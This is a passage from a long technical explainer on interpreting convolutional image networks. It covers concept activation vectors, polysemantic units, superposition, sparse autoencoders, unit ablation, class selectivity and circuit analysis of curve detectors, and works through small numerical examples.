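Here v is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and ∇h(x) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's values for picture x. S is how steeply the zebra score would rise if those values moved slightly in the striped direction. With a gradient of (2, −1, 0.5) and a CAV of (0.6, 0, 0.8), S would be 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. It does not depend on the size of S, so a concept that would raise the zebra score slightly in every photograph gets the highest possible TCAV score.

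A concept activation vector (CAV) can be fitted to any set of pictures, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with different random photographs, and discard the concept unless its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In GoogLeNet and Inception V3, the class "zebra" was sensitive to stripes, "fire engine" to red and "apron" to "female", although none of these concepts was a class label.

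TCAV's developers also tested the method in a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how many of the captions named the wrong class. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see how much it depended on the pictures themselves. The TCAV scores agreed closely with the results.

### Basketballs and the colour orange

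A concept activation vector (CAV) can represent a different concept from the one its user intended. In an example from Freiesleben, someone fits a CAV for basketballs using a set of images in which only the basketballs are orange. The vector may then represent the color orange instead.

Suppose that one unit responds to orange surfaces and another to the black seams of a basketball. Basketballs give the values (1, 1), and the random photographs, which contain nothing orange, give (0, 0). If the classifier leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups, the CAV is (0.71, 0.71), which weights colour and seams equally. Suppose also that the score for the class "tangerine" depends only on the orange unit, so that its gradient is (1, 0). S is then 0.71 for every photograph, and the TCAV score for "basketball" is 1. The user would wrongly conclude that the network uses the concept of a basketball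 to recognise tangerines.

The significance test doesn't detect this mistake, because every batch of random photographs without orange things gives the same CAV. Adding better counterexamples to the random photographs does reveal it. With tangerines, whose activations are (1, 0), the CAV becomes (0, 1), which is the seams unit alone, and S for the tangerine class falls to 0.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) uses the term "concept entanglement" for cases where one vector encodes several concepts, such as both "striped" and "red". *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) looks for entanglement by comparing the vectors for different concepts in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels such as "beard". It finds groups of concepts whose vectors point in similar or opposite directions. Kim and colleagues found a milder case when they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity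 to a CAV for "CEO". The top three pictures showed pinstripes, presumably because CEOs often wear pinstriped suits.

Researchers have tried several remedies, such as adjusting the concept vectors after training so that they are at right angles to each other. *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that these treat individual symptoms, and that the cause is fitting one concept at a time. A separate fit can't distinguish a concept's contribution from those of correlated concepts, so it can make a concept that the network never used look important.

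### Units that respond to several things

The best-known unit with several meanings is in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues studied it with activation maximisation, which adjusts the pixels of a picture step by step to make a unit's value as large as possible. Three runs, with slightly different starting points and objectives, gave pictures in which people see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Olah and colleagues call such a unit polysemantic.

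Freiesleben doubts that pictures like these show much. If the result changes with the starting point, no single picture is representative of the unit, and people tend to see familiar things in ambiguous shapes. This is a fair objection to relying on generated pictures alone. It doesn't apply to the GoogLeNet unit that the MIT group found to respond to both horses and dogs, because the group used photographs.

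The things a unit responds to may have something in common even when they seem unrelated. In AlexNet, unit 66 of conv5 matches sheep, horses and cows. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that it responds to the torso of a grazing animal, which would be a single meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary, and cites Cammarata's argument that seemingly polysemantic units often detect a single coherent pattern. A cat's head and the front of a car both have two round shapes side by side, but it is less clear what the bee has in common with them.

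Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same unit was the best match for several concepts. Some overlap is inevitable with 682 concepts and only 256 units, but the distribution was very uneven. About 15% of the units in the first layer were each the best match for at least 20 concepts, while a substantial share of the units in the later layers were not the best match for any concept.

### Labels with AND, OR and NOT

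If a unit responds to cats and cars, its label could mention both. In 2020 Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection to allow labels that join concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives the example "((cat OR car) AND white)".

The score is still IoU. Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, 50 on cats and 50 on cars, and the whole collection has 200 cat pixels and 200 car pixels. The label "cat" has an IoU of 50/250 = 0.2, and "cat OR car" has 100/400 = 0.25. If half of the cat and car pixels are white, including all those under the mask, "(cat OR car) AND white" has an IoU of 100/200 = 0.5.

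Trying every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, so they used beam search, which keeps only a few of the best formulas at each length and extends those. Beam search can miss the best long formula, because that formula may contain a shorter one that scored badly. La Rosa and Gilpin estimate how high the score of each partial formula could rise with any extension, which lets them rule out most formulas without trying them. Their search is guaranteed to find the best formula of the permitted form and takes about as long as beam search. They find that when concepts overlap, 10–40% of the labels from beam search were not the best available.

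Even the best formula the search finds may not describe what the unit computes. The search chooses from a huge number of formulas, so a long one can fit coincidences in the image collection. A formula such as "cat OR car" also lists a unit's two meanings without explaining why they go together.

### Units that respond to an absence

The NOT in these labels means that the unit's mask tends not to overlap a concept. This could be because the concept suppresses the unit or because the concept has no effect on it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) study suppression directly in *What is Missing?*. They define a unit as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's value.

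A convolutional layer can easily produce such a unit. If p is the value of a unit that detects Irish setters and q the value of one that detects spaniel snouts, then

max(0, p − q)

is high for a setter only when there is no spaniel snout. Network Dissection would probably label this unit "setter", because it looks only at the strongest responses.

To find out how common suppression is, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in a network's last layer before the classifier. They pasted a 48-pixel-wide patch into a random corner of each image and measured the unit's average value. The patches were random, or came from the images that activated the unit most or least.

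| Patch | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

Random patches had little effect, so covering a corner matters little in itself. The least activating patches reduced the average by about two thirds in VGG19 and by more in ResNet-50, so the units don't merely ignore what those patches show. Hesse and colleagues also tried patches showing the concepts that Mu and Andreas's method had marked with NOT. In VGG19, the average was 2.51 with these patches and 2.53 with random ones, so the NOT labels didn't identify what suppresses the units.

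In the examples that Hesse and colleagues show, features of one dog breed suppress a unit that responds to a similar breed, which helps the network tell a Border collie from a Leonberger. Suppression can also hide a shortcut that a network has learned. The researchers trained a network on pictures of skin lesions in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a coloured patch beside it. They used a standard correction during training to discourage the network from treating the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. The corrected network still treated the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy, so it recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one.

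### Three features in two units

The most common explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This can work if features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most images.

Take a layer with two units and three features: dog snouts (a), car wheels (b) and flower petals (c). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The three directions point to the corners of a triangle, 120 degrees apart:

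snout (1, 0), wheel (−0.5, 0.87), petal (−0.5, −0.87)

The layer adds up the directions of whichever features are present. (The two units have no ReLU of their own, so their values can be negative.) The next layer estimates each feature by multiplying the layer's values by that feature's direction, adding up the products and applying ReLU. For snouts, the estimate is

max(0, a − b/2 − c/2)

and the other two follow the same pattern.

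| Present | Layer's values | Estimates (snout, wheel, petal) |
|---|---|---|
| Snout | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| Wheel | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| Petal | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| Snout and wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

The estimates are exact when only one feature is present, because ReLU removes the interference from the other directions. With two features, each estimate is half the correct value, and with three, the layer has the same activations as for an empty picture.

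Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others. Two features are present with probability 3p²(1 − p), which gives a squared error of 0.5, and all three with probability p³, which gives an error of 3. The average error is therefore

1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give snouts and wheels a unit each and always guess p for petals. Its average error is p(1 − p). Superposition has the same error at p = 1/3 and a smaller error when the features are rarer. At p = 0.05, superposition's error is about twelve times smaller.

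Superposition makes the units hard to label. The first unit responds to all three features, and the second is positive for wheels and negative for petals. Each feature still has its own direction, so the second premise can hold approximately even when the third fails.

In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, trained toy networks on made-up features much like these. The networks learned to use superposition when the features were sparse enough, and the change from ignoring a feature to storing it this way was abrupt. The directions often formed regular shapes, like the triangle here. The experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, which can result in polysemantic units.

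The toy networks don't show how much of the polysemanticity in a real CNN comes from superposition. Researchers created the features for those networks, but nobody has a list of the features in photographs. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most work on superposition assumes sparse, uncorrelated features, whereas features of photographs are often correlated. If snouts and wheels always appeared together, arranging the feature directions in a triangle would halve the estimates of both every time, while a layer that gave them one shared direction would lose nothing.

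Units can also be polysemantic without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. The simplest is a rotated layer, like the one that mixed lighting and size in two units although it had room for one factor per unit. The other two are features that a layer represents nonlinearly and representations that can't be broken down into features at all. Rotating the layer would give lighting and size a unit each, but no rotation can do the same for three features in superposition in two dimensions.

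### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer does store sparse features in overlapping directions, one can try to recover them. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the layer's values as a longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given image. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. For a layer's values x, the autoencoder computes a list of feature values f and then a reconstruction x̂:

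f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The W's are matrices of weights, the b's are biases, and f has more entries than x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f(i)|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises large feature values, and λ sets its strength. A common variant, Top-K, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values for each input.

The triangle example shows how the penalty can lead training to the right directions. With one feature for each corner of the triangle, a picture of a wheel has the feature values 0, 1 and 0, so the penalty is λ. Features for the positive and negative values of each unit also reconstruct the wheel perfectly, but they need the values 0.5 and 0.87, so the penalty is 1.37λ. They also have a higher penalty than the corner features for petals, and the same penalty for snouts, so training favours the triangle. *From superposition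 to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) develops the theoretical case for this approach. The approach relies on sparsity as the kind of built-in preference that Locatello and colleagues showed to be necessary, and it can fail if the features aren't sparse.

Researchers developed the method mainly on language models, but it also works on image networks to some extent. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of several image models, including a ConvNeXt. Many of the resulting features respond most strongly to pictures that share an obvious theme. Others are still mixed, including one that responds to animals, textures, boats and food, and another that responds to islands and musical instruments.

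Filus and Pokuciński also show that the improvement is hard to measure, since researchers don't agree on how to score whether a feature has a single meaning. One existing score uses another network to compare the pictures that activate a feature, and the result depends heavily on which network is used. Filus and Pokuciński instead take pairs of those pictures and calculate what share of the autoencoder features active in either picture are active in both. The two scores rank the two mixed features in opposite orders. The new score doesn't need an outside network, but each feature's score is calculated from the same autoencoder's other features.

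Cirillo and colleagues describe a different method, which changes the CNN itself by inserting extra layers to split polysemantic units into units with one meaning each. After some further training, the new network performs about as well as the original. Its features are part of the network's computation, unlike an autoencoder's features, which describe a layer from outside.

### How far the features depend on the method

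The features an autoencoder finds depend on how many the researcher lets it use. Suppose a layer represents two breeds of dog as (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3). An autoencoder limited to one dog feature would use the direction (1, 0), with a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 for each breed. With two, it can reconstruct both breeds exactly at almost the same sparsity penalty, so it splits "dog" into one feature for each breed. With more features, it might also split each breed by pose or colour.

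One reply is that the broad description and the more detailed one are both correct, just as a spaniel is also a dog. That seems reasonable, but it means the number of features depends partly on the level of detail chosen and can't be determined from the network alone.

Zhang and colleagues show that adding more features to the list doesn't always help either. In an autoencoder that uses ReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the layer's space. The region where several features are all active is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a layer represented chair size along a line, two features could isolate medium chairs, with one active above a lower limit and the other below an upper limit. No set of jointly active features could isolate small and large chairs from medium ones, because the line between small and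 large passes through medium. The same difficulty can arise in separating a narrow concept from the rest of a broader one. Cirillo and colleagues add that the list may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for.

The features can also depend on the training run, because an autoencoder starts from random weights and may learn a different set each time. A feature that appears in only one run could reflect that run more than the network. Training several autoencoders on the same layer and keeping the features they share would be a sensible precaution, though a feature might recur because the method tends to produce it.

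More troublingly, when researchers fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, the usual summary scores were often indistinguishable from those for trained models. One explanation they consider is that the input data already contains sparse, overlapping features, which random weights largely preserve. The features would then be real, but would reflect the data rather than what the network learned. The researchers also found that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, so the objection is mainly to relying on summary scores.

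The same concern applies to CNNs. Since Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour from an untrained AlexNet, an autoencoder might well find a "red" feature there too. To show that training produced such a feature in a layer, one would have to run the same autoencoder on the untrained network as well.

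## Whether the network relies on its concept units

A high overlap score shows that a unit responds to beds, but not that the network uses the unit to recognise bedrooms. Freiesleben's second condition for representing a concept requires that removing the unit also removes the concept's role in the prediction. In his example, part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network without it can no longer solve addition problems that it used to solve.

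Researchers usually test whether a network relies on a concept unit through ablation. They set the unit's output to zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure what the network now gets wrong.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used ablation to find out whether units that strongly prefer one class matter more than other units. They measured the preference with a class selectivity index:

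selectivity = (m − r)/(m + r)

Here m is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most, and r is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for its preferred class and 1 for the rest has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

They removed units one at a time from a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer CNN trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In the digit network, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing it (0.095). In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing others. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers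 showed no relationship. In the ResNet, too, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

Other experiments by Morcos and colleagues suggested that networks that do well on new pictures depend less on any one unit. The researchers trained some networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster than normal ones as the researchers removed units. Among 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. The researchers warned that studying highly selective units one at a time "may be misleading".

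They also noted that they measured selectivity for classes, not features. A unit can detect a concept perfectly and still have low class selectivity. Suppose a network sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. One unit detects beds perfectly and another detects sky perfectly, and each has an average activation of 4 in scenes with its concept and 0 in the others. If four of the classes contain beds, the bed unit averages 4 for its preferred class and 3 × 4/364 ≈ 0.03 for the rest, so its selectivity is 0.98. If half of the classes contain sky, the sky unit averages about 2 for the rest and its selectivity is only 0.33. The two units are equally good detectors, so a result about class selectivity doesn't carry over directly to concept units.

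### Damage to single classes

The MIT group replied in the same year with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), which looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on Places365, unit 115 of conv5 responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Such losses are hard to see in an average over 365 classes, because a 50-point drop in one class lowers the average by only 50/365 ≈ 0.14 points.

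For more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Some of this could be chance, because each class has only 200 test pictures and the largest of 365 noisy drops will look big even if the removal doesn't affect any class in particular. To check, the researchers rotated the layer, set one random direction to zero and rotated it back. This hurt the worst-hit class less than removing a unit did, so chance can't explain the whole effect. In the examples they show, the affected classes also fit what the unit responds to. For instance, removing a unit that responds to wheels hurt classes in which wheels are an important part.

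For each class, the researchers removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose loss would most reduce accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 percentage points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made a negligible difference.

Freiesleben finds the results for single units unconvincing. He puts the typical loss for a class at around 8% and expects that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The sequences of removals give some reason to doubt this, since removing ten well-chosen units severely impaired the network's detection of a class. But the researchers chose those units for the harm their removal caused, not for a shared label, so the results don't show what removing the airplane units would do.

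The two groups agree about the measurements. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective units tended to do less damage to overall accuracy, but more to the worst-affected class. The second relationship was strong, though weaker for units that matched a labelled concept well, probably because a concept such as "bed" is useful for several classes.

### Twenty units for recognising ski resorts

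Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed larger groups of units from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on training images, then removed groups of units and tested the network on new images. They measured how accurately it distinguished that class from all other scenes, weighting the two sides equally so that chance was 50%. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

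| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other classes followed the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead reduced it by only 3.6 points.

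The four most important units for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The removals show that recognising a ski resort depends on a small part of the layer, but not that the network does it by finding these things, because the researchers chose the units by importance, not by label. Recognition could depend on a small part of the layer even if none of the units there matched anything people have a word for.

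The twenty units also matter for classes other than ski resorts. With 365 classes and 20 important units for each, a unit is among the top 20 for about 365 × 20/512 ≈ 14 classes on average. The 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy amounts to a total loss of roughly 250 points across the classes. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of those points, so other classes must lose the rest. Scenes with snow or mountains seem likely candidates.

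### From importance to labels

To compare importance with interpretability, Bau and colleagues counted the classes for which each unit was among the four most important. Units important to many classes tended to match their labels better, as measured by IoU, than units important to one class or none, though this is only a correlation.

Zhou and colleagues ran a more specific test of whether a unit's concepts predict which scene class suffers most when the unit is removed. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights and measured how well each conv5 unit matched each of Broden's concepts. Using the units of three networks, they fitted a simple classifier to predict the most affected class from these scores. On the units of the other two networks, it was right 38.7% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Predictions from class selectivity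 were almost as accurate (38.1%). The test is the best evidence that labels carry information about a unit's role, because the classifier made its predictions for networks it had not learned from.

Attacks on a classifier give a further hint that it relies on its concept units. Bau and colleagues altered a photograph of a ski resort, too slightly for people to notice, so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where the photograph showed none. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original class and the new one. This evidence is limited, because an attack can hardly change the answer without changing units that affect it.

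The most direct test of a label is to choose units by the label alone and then remove them. Bau and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns random numbers into realistic pictures. In a GAN that draws churches, they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. The number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures, while the buildings stayed the same and the network filled in walls and windows that trees had hidden. Activating 20 door units added doors to buildings, but almost never to the sky or to trees. These units come close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions, but they were tested as a group, and the network draws pictures instead of classifying them.

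Newer tests on classifiers also choose units before measuring the damage. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 by choosing the eight units that most favour a given class. Removing them disrupted correct classifications 34.7 percentage points more often than removing eight random units. Amplifying units that favour a different class switched the prediction to that class 69.6 points more often than amplifying random units. For deer, the gap for removals was only 4.7 points, so the method doesn't work equally well for every class.

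*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) uses a region of a photograph, such as the tail of a Birman cat, to choose which units to remove. It reconstructs a picture from each unit and measures how much of the picture's energy falls on the region. Removing the units whose pictures concentrated most on the tail had a greater effect on the class prediction, and the ranking from that one photograph also worked for other pictures of the class. Both 2026 studies support the idea that a unit's preferences indicate its role, but neither tests concept labels like those of Network Dissection.

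The idea that a network relies on its concept units may not hold for other designs. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports an ablation test on a vision transformer. In the deeper half of the network, removing the pattern of activity that correlated best with a class hurt performance on other classes more than on that class.

### Training networks to be less selective

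Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, set out to avoid a basic limitation of ablation. Ablation removes a unit from a network whose other weights developed alongside it, so the damage shows what this particular network depends on, but not whether a network has to learn such units to do well. Ablation can also miss a property that matters, because removing one of several units that carry the same information may change nothing.

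Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training. They added a term to the loss function:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

Selectivity is averaged within each layer and then across layers, which keeps the largest layers from dominating the average. The output layer is left out because it has to be selective for classes. Training minimises the loss, so a negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it.

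For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, setting α to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With selectivity reduced to 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the extra term, and it fell with further reductions. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by 2 points. A tenfold cut lowered accuracy by about 1 point in a network similar to VGG-16. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest setting tested.

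A network could satisfy the new term by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units, as in the rotated layers described earlier. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by looking for the weighted combinations with the highest possible selectivity. That maximum also fell as they strengthened the term, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum barely changed. This makes sense because a classifier needs to separate the classes by the time it reaches its output.

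These results show that a network can do without much of its class selectivity, but they are weaker evidence about concept units. In the earlier example, the extra term would heavily penalize the bed unit, which has a selectivity of 0.98, and penalize the sky unit much less. A network trained this way might still have many units that match objects, if those objects appear in many classes. Scoring the networks with Network Dissection would show whether it does. Some kinds of selectivity seem to matter for accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units with a strong preference for edges of a particular orientation reduced accuracy more than removing units with a weak one.

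Selectivity can also affect how networks handle altered pictures, even when their accuracy on ordinary pictures is similar. In *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kinds of network on such pictures. Less selective networks did better on pictures with natural corruptions, by up to 4 points on Tiny ImageNet, but were easier to fool with changes designed to cause mistakes.

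### How both sets of results can hold

A trained network may rely on units that another network, trained differently, would never need. Take a task with three classes, bedroom, waterfall and airfield, which a network recognises by beds (b), water (w) and airplanes (a). Each picture contains exactly one of the three. In the first network, each unit detects one thing, and its value is the score for the matching class. In the second, each unit responds to two things:

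u1 = b + w, u2 = b + a, u3 = w + a

The second network computes its scores as

bedroom = u1 + u2 − u3

waterfall = u1 + u3 − u2

airfield = u2 + u3 − u1

A picture with a bed gives the units the values 1, 1 and 0, and the scores are 2, 0 and 0. The other two classes work in the same way, so both networks are always right. Now set the first unit of each network to zero and break ties at random:

| | One thing per unit | Two things per unit |
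|---|---|---|
| Selectivity of each unit | 1 | 0.33 |
| Accuracy before removal | 100% | 100% |
| Bedrooms after removal | 33% | 50% |
| Waterfalls after removal | 100% | 50% |
| Airfields after removal | 100% | 100% |
| Average after removal | 78% | 67% |

Removing the selective unit does less damage on average, as Morcos and colleagues found in their CIFAR-10 network and Zhou and colleagues found in AlexNet. It also does more damage to one class, an effect that only Zhou and colleagues measured. The first network clearly relies on its bed unit, but the second does the same task equally well without one, as Leavitt and Morcos's results suggest real networks can. A network can therefore rely on a unit that the task doesn't require, and only reliance matters for explaining the predictions of an existing network.

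Real networks also have spare units. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) propose in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution* that selective units seem unimportant because other units can replace them. They generated an image to activate one unit as strongly as possible relative to the rest of its layer, then counted how many other units in the layer still responded more strongly than that unit. In a small CNN trained on CIFAR-10, selective units had more of these potential substitutes, particularly in the early layers. The pattern disappeared in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, so substitution can't be a general explanation. The count also depends on the scale of each unit's activations, because a unit whose values are always large will look like a substitute for many others.

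Combining layers can also hide a relationship between a unit's selectivity and its importance, because selectivity differs greatly from layer to layer. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) confirms that selectivity is a poor guide to importance when comparing units from different layers. But in its tests on ReLU networks, which removed growing groups of units from one layer at a time, more selective units tended to matter more.

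### Selective units at the start of training

Ordinary training produces strong selectivity, even though networks may be able to do without so much of it. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s over 90 epochs (passes through the training images) on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the first three of the network's four main blocks of layers, but stayed high in the last.

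Removing the most selective units from the earlier blocks did more damage in the first epochs of training than later, although the effect was unclear in one of the three blocks. Even in those epochs, removing units in random order did more damage. In the last block, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training. This helps to explain why the MIT group, which worked mainly on the last convolutional layers, found that selective units matter.

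Ranadive and colleagues then used Leavitt and Morcos's extra term to suppress selectivity in the first three blocks. Strong suppression (α = −20) from the start of training made the network significantly less accurate. When they waited until after the first epoch, it was about as accurate as a normal network. Encouraging extra selectivity in the early epochs didn't help.

They suggest that a network behaves almost like a single weighted sum at the start of training, so its later layers can use crude class signals from the earlier ones as a shortcut. The early and late layers did have unusually similar representations during those epochs, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If they are right, many selective units in the earlier layers of a finished network are left over from a stage of training when they were useful. A label for such a unit could be accurate but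 explain little about the finished network's predictions.

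## Reading the weights that connect units

Removing a unit shows which predictions depend on it, but not how the unit detects beds or what later layers do with its output. The weights determine both, and they are the parameters that critics call unexplained.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out to explain the weights themselves. They worked mainly on InceptionV1, and most of them were at OpenAI, an AI company. Their essay makes three claims, which they describe as speculative:

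1. Networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in a layer's space and often to single units. People can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, and people can understand these too. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights between them.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The essay calls this universality.

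The first claim allows for combinations of units, so it fits Fong and Vedaldi's finding that combinations usually match concepts better than single units do. The second claim directly addresses the complaint about parameters.

### Weights as small pictures

The filters in AlexNet's first layer are easy to read because each weight multiplies a colour value at a known pixel. In later layers, a weight multiplies the value of another unit, so it means little until one knows what that unit responds to. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares the problem to a computer program with lines such as "is_curve = ???" and "is_dog = ???". Labelling a unit supplies the variable's name, and the weights are the missing code that computes its value.

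If a layer uses five-by-five filters, the weights from one earlier unit to one later unit form a five-by-five grid, which can be drawn as a small picture. Activity at a given position in the earlier unit excites the later unit (raises its value) if the weight there is positive and inhibits it (lowers its value) if the weight is negative.

Take a unit that detects arches, with made-up weights. One earlier unit responds to short pieces of an arch, and another responds to the same pieces upside down (dots stand for weights of zero):

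```
from the arch-piece unit     from the upside-down unit
 .  .  .  .  .                .  .  .  .  .
 .  1  1  1  .                . -1 -1 -1  .
 1  .  .  .  1               -1  .  .  . -1
 .  .  .  .  .                .  .  .  .  .
 .  .  .  .  .                .  .  .  .  .
```

Suppose the bias is −2 and an earlier unit has the value 1 wherever it finds its pattern.

| Picture | Excitation | Inhibition | Sum with bias | Output after ReLU |
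|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete arch | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Arch with two of its five pieces hidden | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squiggles that activate both earlier units at all five positions | 5 | −5 | −2 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the squiggles would score as highly as the complete arch. The two small pictures show the shape the unit detects and how it distinguishes that shape from a busy texture.

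Many connections in InceptionV1 have an extra step that first combines the earlier layer's activation maps into fewer maps. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps to get one picture per pair of units. This ignores a ReLU between the steps, so the pictures are approximations.

### Ten curve detectors

The best-studied circuit leads to ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly at a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), who studied these units in *Curve Detectors*, expected to understand them in a week but spent months. They did some of the most laborious tests only on unit 379.

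The researchers began with activation maximisation, which produced pictures of curves every time, even when they added a reward for variety. This partly answers Freiesleben's worry that such pictures depend on the starting point. But the pictures only show what activates a unit most strongly, so the researchers also looked at photographs across the unit's whole range of activation.

Unit 379 is active in only 11% of cases. The photographs that activate it most strongly show clear curves in its preferred orientation. Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect activate it more weakly. Photographs that put its value near zero before ReLU mostly show straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Network Dissection would have examined only the strongest of these responses.

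Many of the photographs at the top of the range show clocks, but the curves in them produce unit 379's high values. The researchers found this when they checked whether the unit was a clock detector. They multiplied each value in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to the unit, then generated pictures from the products. Before ReLU, the unit's value is the sum of these products plus the bias, so each product is the contribution of one value in the previous layer.

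Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's values, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images without a curve. The groups mostly had different ranges of activation, but he had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated the unit. Pictures of the contributions showed subtle curves in many of these images, and the researchers conclude that in these cases the unit detects curves better than a person. That conclusion seems a little hasty, because the pictures are built from features of the previous layer. Those features include curve and line detectors, so the pictures might show curves even where the unit has misfired.

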